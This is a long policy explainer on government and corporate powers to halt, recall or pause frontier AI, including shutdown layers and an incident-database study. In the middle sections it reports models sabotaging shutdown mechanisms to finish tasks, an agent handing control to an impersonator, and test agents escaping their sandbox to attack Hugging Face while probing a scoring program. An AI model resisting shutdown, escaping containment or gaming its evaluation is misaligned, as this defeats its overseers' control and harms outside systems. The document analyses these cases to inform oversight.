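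The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, backed by civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also create an official who licenses independent organisations to assess AI companies. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published on 16 October is weaker on both points. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough".

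The leaked bill is also weaker than what Amodei had proposed four months earlier. His June plan is based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Every AI model above a certain amount of training computation would have to undergo outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could run the tests, as could private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. A plane maker similarly has to show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, whereas under the leaked bill the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. In November Amodei also supported a power to block risky training.

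Aviation is an imperfect comparison. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, and engineers broadly know which parts can fail. Developers release new AI models every few months, and users can discover abilities that no test covered. Governments would therefore need the power to recall models as well as test them before release, and Amodei's plan includes a recall power.

As of mid-September, none of the American bills had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), which covers the Senate proposals. The House was unlikely to act before the midterm elections, according to WLRN. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

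California has come closer to a shutdown law than Congress has. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Senate Bill 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can seek fines if they don't, but the law does not let officials block a model for being too dangerous.

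### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

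The Commission can first demand documents and test the model, including through access to its source code. It may then open talks with the developer and make any resulting safety promises legally binding. This process gives the developer much more opportunity to respond than Anthropic had on 12 June, but it would take longer than an order that applies the same evening.

EU law defines the procedure for intervening more precisely than the grounds. The Commission may demand safety measures when its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. But Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", so judges would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

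The power is also limited to the EU market. The Commission could remove an American model from sale in Europe but not stop its developer from using a prototype in California. National regulators have also acted alone. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it changed its privacy information and users' rights. People elsewhere kept their access because a company can block users by location fairly easily. Anthropic had to disconnect everyone because the directive it received depended on nationality rather than location.

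### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

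Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

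The Pentagon has a legitimate concern that a commander can't rely on a system if its supplier might restrict it during an operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed that by buying from another supplier. The designation also affects what the Pentagon's contractors may use.

The appeals ruling is awkward for supporters of shutdown laws because the court treated a developer's continuing influence over its models as a reason to exclude it from military supply chains. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to disable their models. The government could reconcile the two positions by accepting a shutdown mechanism only if officials decide when to use it, but a company would then have little room to refuse a use of its models that it considered wrong.

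### How courts test a blanket halt

The Fable 5 directive and the Pentagon's designation each targeted one company. A halt for a whole industry would also stop developers who had done nothing wrong. An American court considered that problem after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In May the Interior Department suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Companies that served the rigs challenged the suspension in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*.

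On 22 June the judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium without deciding whether deepwater drilling was dangerous in general. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give a rational connection between the facts it has found and the action it takes, and Feldman concluded that the department had probably failed to do so. It had not properly explained why an accident on one rig meant that the others were unsafe, or why it set the threshold at 500 feet. Its report had also given the impression that outside engineers supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed only other safety recommendations.

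The drilling companies gained little from winning. On 12 July the department issued a new suspension, which it explained at greater length and based on the type of equipment in use rather than the depth of the water. It covered most of the same rigs and lasted until October. Feldman later held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his order had blocked the first moratorium without forbidding a second.

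A halt on all frontier training after an incident at one company would raise similar questions. Officials would have to show that other developers' models shared the fault, explain any computation threshold and justify the halt's length. Evidence that several companies used the same weak type of test environment, for example, would support a broad halt better than one break-in at OpenAI. Specific conditions for resuming training would also help, because they would tie the length of the halt to a problem that developers could fix.

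But this kind of review does not cover decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts them from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that Feldman applied. A company in Anthropic's position would instead have to argue that the government had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion LegalTech did. Congress could also order a moratorium itself, and courts do not require Congress to explain its statutes the way agencies must explain their decisions.

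### Vague triggers, political abuse and capture

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Paul raised a similar complaint in the Senate, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude nearly all medical software, which partly addresses his concern. A prescription tool that ran on a large company's model would still fail when the model went offline, but the bill would let officials require the developer to move such services to a backup or an earlier version.

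Clear triggers for government action, such as a count of 10 deaths, tend to be met only after the harm has happened. Officials might be able to act earlier if the trigger were a model pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but that description could also fit many ordinary software faults. Requiring a proportionate response makes false alarms less harmful, because officials might respond to a doubtful case with only a temporary limit on one ability.

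Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though regulators would need to check a scale written by the companies it applies to.

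A system of private letters carries an obvious risk of political abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a say in who gets early access could let them act against companies in conflict with the administration. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it received the export directive. That does not prove retaliation, and OpenAI also had to delay a model, but suspicion is hard to dispel because the evidence is secret.

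Supporters of a halting law reply that the government already uses such power, so rejecting a law would not keep officials out of these decisions. A law could require published criteria, a written explanation and a quick hearing before a judge. Anthropic objected to the directive but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, also wants the government to have that power and considers voluntary schemes insufficient. A new law would restrain officials only if it also limited their use of export controls. Without that limit, officials would gain a second way to stop a model and could still use export controls as they do now.

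Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape regulation to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies can afford testers and lawyers more easily than start-ups can, so strict rules might protect them from competition. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, or by adjusting audits to a company's revenue and resources, as the Frontier Act would.

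Large companies can also benefit from weak rules. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model. An exemption for start-ups would not change that. Lawmakers would have to assess separately how much each rule would cost a newcomer and how much it would restrain the company proposing it.

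## Can an AI system already in use be stopped?

An order to withdraw an AI system works only if someone can carry it out. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because it hosted the model. An AI agent can be harder to stop, because it may run on one company's servers, rely on another company's model and act on the systems of several more.

### From escalators to AI agents

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, divides stopping an AI system into four elements: what people can interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" reduces all this to an engineering problem.

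On an escalator, all four elements are simple. Anyone can see a trapped rider and press the red stop button, without permission or training. Yet in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator near Boston for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

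A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. Trained operators have to shut it down in a set order, and the worker who notices a problem may not be allowed to act on it. California's rules for oil refineries therefore let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Warnings can also be hard to interpret. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff misread alarms, and a gas leak killed four workers.

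On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the train behind it. Victorian guards had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Leaving that decision to the driver is usually safer, but passengers need to know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at a London Underground station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

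AI agents can be hard to stop because no single company controls every part, an abrupt halt can leave work half finished, and the agent may resist. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations the rate of resistance was about 16%. Agents can also obey the wrong person. One agent deleted its own files and handed control to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's, so a stop command needs a reliable check on who sent it.

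Perez points out that a model only produces output, such as a request to send an email, which a separate program carries out. That program is ordinary software, so people can cancel its passwords or cut its connections no matter what the model writes. A reliable way to stop an agent should therefore work from outside the model, through controls the agent can't change. This is harder if the agent is good at breaking into computers, since it may gain access nobody gave it.

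### What stopped AI in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often people stop harmful AI, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using the same instructions. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies or other private organisations, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms or infrastructure providers, and 32 from a technical cutoff built into the system.

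The 80% figure includes incidents in which the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete, so it does not mean that four-fifths of harmful AI systems stay in use. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident counts as having no stop because the collision was already over.

Another limitation is that the database contains only reported incidents. If a cutoff works so quickly that nobody gets hurt, there may be nothing to report, so the study likely undercounts successful stops, and probably built-in cutoffs most of all.

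The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of cases, on what stopped it in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, these results score 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez resolved the disagreements by applying rules fixed in advance and reviewing cases personally. Most of the remaining doubtful cases counted as stops, and counting them as non-stops would raise the no-stop rate to about 86%. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly for their difficulty or seriousness, and recoded five.

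In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but something needed to do so was missing. The table shows what was missing for each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technical means missing | Share that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
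| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The overall legal share of 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. But Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical problem. Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 28%.

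In 35 cases, an agent could have been stopped in principle, but something needed to stop it was missing. In 30 of them, there was no technical means of stopping it. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so we can learn little from them about the agents that companies now use for office work and programming. A system resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

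### What the rules leave out

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping AI. These are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law cover stopping a system already in use. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a licence.

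The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a "safe state", but does not define that state. None of the forty documents specifies the order in which to shut down an agent's parts or who may authorize a restart. Thirteen American laws on companion chatbots require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the company to end the conversation.

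An AI system can sometimes be stopped without a legal duty, since private decisions to stop were the most common kind in the incident study. But a company with no duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism may discover during an emergency that it has no such mechanism.

### Where a shutdown can act

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent starts paying fraudsters. The shop could cancel the agent's access to its payment account, the model's provider could stop answering its requests, or the cloud company could shut down its server. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. At the hardware level, for instance, an operator could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. The table combines the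 guide's approach with Perez's account of what each kind of halt misses.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What a halt can do | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The organisation using the agent | Cut off its tools and accounts | Completed actions, and other tools it can reach |
| Model provider | The company hosting the model | Stop the model answering | Instructions already sent, and agents that switch to another model |
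| Cloud | The server's operator | Shut down the program that runs the agent | Copies of the program started elsewhere |
| Chips and power | Chip makers, data centres and utilities | Stop computation on that hardware | Copies on other hardware, and effects on outside systems |
| Network | Internet providers and the owners of connected systems | Block one address or disconnect many | Traffic from other addresses, and work done offline |

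In the shop's case, cancelling access to the payment account is the best first step because it stops the refunds without affecting anyone else. Having the cloud company close a whole data centre would also stop them, but it would disconnect thousands of unrelated customers. Stopping the system at any layer would not recover the money already paid out.

Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to establish where an incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad interventions at once, and these may depend on voluntary help. A participant in the coalition of internet companies that tried to contain Conficker, a computer worm from 2008, recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't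 want to do".

Some researchers propose chips that stop running unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. This would help when nobody can find or reach the operator in time. But manufacturers would have to build the controls into the chips before selling them, and a fault in the authorisation system could shut down useful services. Perez found no law in force that requires such controls.

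Most of these layers may not work on open-weight models, because the developer and the cloud company cannot switch off a copy that someone runs on their own computer. Officials would have to find the computer and seize it, cut its power or disconnect it from the internet, and other copies would still be running. Chip controls would help only on hardware that has them.

A legal order does not solve this problem either. The shutdown duty in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 covered only copies under the developer's control, not those that others had downloaded. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied because, as Perez notes, outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model is gone. If thousands of unknown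 people had downloaded a model, a regulator would not know whom to ask for such a statement. The most dependable controls are therefore deciding whether to publish the weights and defending the systems that a copied model might attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had defences that stopped an attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had not recognised the attack as its own. It was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and about 700 joined the attack.

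Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* reports that Hugging Face did not know at first where the attack was coming from. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC that the company had faced 17,000 attacks from various internet addresses in a very short time, but had contained the breach. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI announced this on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face published a warning.

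OpenAI could have shut down its test, but it did not know that its agents were attacking anyone, even though its engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic months earlier. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only protect its own systems, so it could not have stopped the agents if they had moved on to a company with weaker security. OpenAI's later promise to raise alerts within 30 minutes addresses its lack of awareness, provided that its monitors recognise an attack.

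Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded complete records so that independent researchers could investigate (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, whereas early accounts had said they were after the answers. Hugging Face would have been unwise to wait for that explanation before cutting the agents off.

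### Conditions for starting again

Aviation regulators also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before they had established why two of the aircraft crashed. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, within days of the second crash. Europe followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The American order let aircraft already in the air complete their flights.

Investigators pointed to the flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor and the pilots, and to failures in regulators' certification of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months, and listed the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. The return to service involved new software, new pilot training and a regulator's review.

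Before the grounded aircraft could return, airlines had to show that they had fixed the danger. Perez notes that the FAA set no return date in advance and did not require the accident investigation to be finished first. A fixed date could have let dangerous aircraft back too early or kept safe ones on the ground too long. Waiting until every question about the crashes was answered could also have caused unnecessary delay.

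Anthropic's Fable 5 also returned only after a fix, but no law required the fix. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September pause.

An AI model may also be harder to clear for return to service than an aircraft. Engineers could identify the 737 MAX's faulty software and correct it on every plane. But a developer can block one kind of bad behaviour in a model and miss a closely related kind, so the tests before a restart should include situations the developer did not use when designing the fix.

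### California's bar on Waymo

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows how a problem can return after an apparent fix. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

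California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the state calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, although Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company also suspended freeway rides in other states.

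The bar seems hard to reconcile with Waymo's overall record. Waymo calculates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is about three fewer per million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

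But we can learn little about freeways from these comparisons. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) explains that Waymo based its comparison on surface streets, where its cars do most of their driving. The independent study covered no highway driving, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, and its human average included drivers who were tired, distracted or drunk. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety expert, worries that overall figures can hide unusual cases. For example, a car with an excellent average record could still be dangerous to a road crew working behind a barrier.

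Stopping Waymo altogether would probably have caused more injuries. Waymo's figures imply that replacing its cars with average human drivers on city streets would lead to about three more injury crashes per million miles. California avoided most of that harm by leaving the street service running. But the narrower bar on freeway driving may still cause some harm. Engadget expects it to change routes, ride lengths and fares, and some passengers may switch to human drivers. Waymo's own cars may also have to travel further on city streets, where crashes are generally more common than on highways. Nobody can calculate the net effect without a good estimate of how safe Waymo is on freeways.

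The regulator should therefore update the bar as evidence arrives. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which would provide some of that evidence at less risk. The July return also suggests that a halt should not end just because the company judges that it has fixed the problem.

### When the halt is the danger

Shutting a system down can cause harm. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying the air brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Similarly, switching off an AI agent that controls a power grid could leave the grid unstable if the agent was halfway through moving electricity from one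 area to another.

Switching off an AI system does more harm as people come to rely on it more, even if the system is no more dangerous than before. Suppose a hospital examines 600 scans a day with AI and could examine 400 without it. Switching the AI off for three days would leave a backlog of 600 scans. If the hospital's doctors lost practice and could examine only 250 a day unaided, the backlog would be 1,050.

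That makes it harder to justify a halt on early evidence. Suppose a fault would cause harm H with probability p, and a halt would cost C but prevent a share s of the harm. The halt is worthwhile if

p × s × H > C, or p > C/(s × H).

Suppose a fault would cause harm H of 100 if it is real, and halting the system would cause harm C of 5. If the halt prevents all the harm from the fault, it is worthwhile once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5%. If people come to depend on the system and C rises to 40, the threshold rises to 40%. If, in addition, half the harm from the fault would continue after the halt because copies of the system are still running elsewhere, the threshold rises to 80%. Officials might then reasonably wait for strong evidence, and much of the damage could happen before they have it.

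Fallbacks lower C, so less evidence is needed to act. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI outage, such as treating urgent patients, authorising payments or supplying water. The hospital in the example would not need to examine all 600 scans without AI, but it would need a way to find the urgent ones. It could also have its doctors regularly work without AI so that they keep the skills needed to carry out a written plan.

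Perez wants physical equipment controlled by AI to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone nearby can use. If an AI agent let an oven overheat, a child at home alone could turn the oven off without a password. A manual control can't stop an agent acting through computers elsewhere, so Perez also suggests delaying some actions that people can't reverse. A bank could hold an unusually large transfer for an hour, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a month. These delays would need exceptions for emergencies, because holding up a payment for urgent medical care could be more dangerous than letting it through.

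Organisations should also keep copies of essential records where the agent can't change them, and practise restoring them. Otherwise they might stop a faulty agent and then not know which patients need treatment or which bills they have paid. The authority that orders a halt also needs its own fallback if it uses the same AI system to coordinate its response.

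## Should frontier AI be slowed, paused or banned, and would rivals comply?

Shutting down an AI system does more harm once people depend on it, which is one reason to hold back the next frontier models before anyone uses them. Some proposals would only prepare governments to hold models back later, while others would ban certain kinds of AI for good. Lifland (2026), of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes one of the stricter positions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The table compares this with four other proposals.

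| Proposal | What triggers it | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | A later decision by governments | AI research done by AI | Not stated |
| Amodei's waiting period (November 2026) | Each significantly more capable model | Using that model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Lifland's pause | Nothing further; it should start now | AI research in the United States, then worldwide | Great confidence that dangerous AI can be built safely, or failed talks with China |
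| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Nothing further; it should start now | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Passage of the law | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | Nothing for the ban; comprehensive federal rules for the pause |

### Preparing for a slowdown

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI development, but does not call for a slowdown now. People could therefore sign it even if they disagreed about when to use those means. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 early signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The total later reached 1,324, according to Simon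 Willison.

According to a tally quoted by Mowshowitz, the signatories include about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so these percentages are weak evidence of what other staff think.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the letter is too mild. Experts disagree about whether AI has a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, and Soares argues that a bridge would be closed immediately if estimates of its chance of collapsing varied that widely. Mowshowitz replies that fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

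### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's September essay set out three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, limits agreed among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. His November essay proposes five principles for American law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists in full:

1. Companies must assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
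2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit models, and the government may block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies must give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's.
4. Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government may block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of ability without safeguards to match.

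Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could mostly set stricter rules than the federal law, and that companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Researchers would have time to study each new model before it helped build the next. Lifland's modelling suggests that, if the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates from a wide range. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit,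 told TechCrunch that the industry could still come dangerously close to full self-improvement.

Waiting to use a new model would slow research only slightly if AI barely speeds it up, because last season's model would be almost as useful as this season's. The delay would be longer if each new model made research much faster. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this point about a similar rule, and suggests that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may therefore find that rule acceptable.

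Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States could slow down alone without China catching up.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this objection applies to an American pause that China does not join. Amodei has also cited AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, but Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

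### Banning superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatures when AI Safety Newsletter covered it in 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support for ending it. It does not say who would decide whether those conditions had been met. Scientists could disagree for decades, or a government could declare a consensus that most scientists denied.

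The Sanders-Casar bill does not provide for lifting its ban if researchers prove that a superintelligent system is safe. Congress would have to repeal the ban before anyone could build the system. Supporters may consider that an advantage, because it would leave the decision to elected politicians.

The bill also needs a workable definition of superintelligence. According to WLRN, a summary defines it as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Current models already outperform most people at mathematics and programming, so the first part could cover existing systems unless the law requires them to match people at nearly everything. The second part describes the danger better, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

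### The case for carrying on

President Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These views are hard to reconcile, because rules that would ruin the leading companies are a poor way to protect them from competition.

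Sacks has some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as Scientific American notes. But the economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas this argument is public. A company can also be right about a danger even if it profits from the response.

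Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 that constant talk of doom scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Huang has an interest in the outcome too, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Still, some safety work needs capable models, which is why Amodei thought 2023 was too early for a pause.

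Slowing down would also delay medical and economic benefits, and could give officials a power they misuse. Fist, Khan and colleagues take these drawbacks seriously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They are not certain that slowing down is worthwhile, but want the government to prepare for it by taking steps that would be useful anyway. One reason is that a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres.

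### What a limit could cap

Governments can slow AI by limiting the computing power that goes into it, the use of AI in AI research, the release of models, or the risk a company may take. The AI Futures Project has developed versions of most of these limits.

| What is capped | Example | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | At least 70% of a company's computing serves customers | Auditors examine how the company uses its chips | Better methods get more from the same chips |
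| AI's share of research | Only models at least nine months old may help | Auditors examine what newer models are doing | AI research is hard to separate from other programming |
| Release dates | The government sees a model 30 days before others | Officials compare dates | Companies can carry on with internal work |
| Assessed risk | A 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Outside experts estimate the risk | Estimates depend on judgement |

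The AI Futures Project's plan for computing power would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for making models more capable. Companies might label ordinary research as safety work, so they would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since customers could otherwise do research on their behalf.

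A cap on release dates is the easiest to enforce but may have the least effect on the dangers that worry Amodei. A company could build three more generations of models while the public waited for the first. Requiring companies to release models to the public before using them for AI research would instead give outsiders a chance to notice problems first.

Risk is closest to what people care about. Under a risk cap, a company could move quickly if it had strong evidence of safety, and would have to stop using a model that behaved badly. But the AI Futures Project's example shows how much danger such a cap might allow. With three companies each running a 1% risk every month, the chance of disaster over 17 months is

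1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%.

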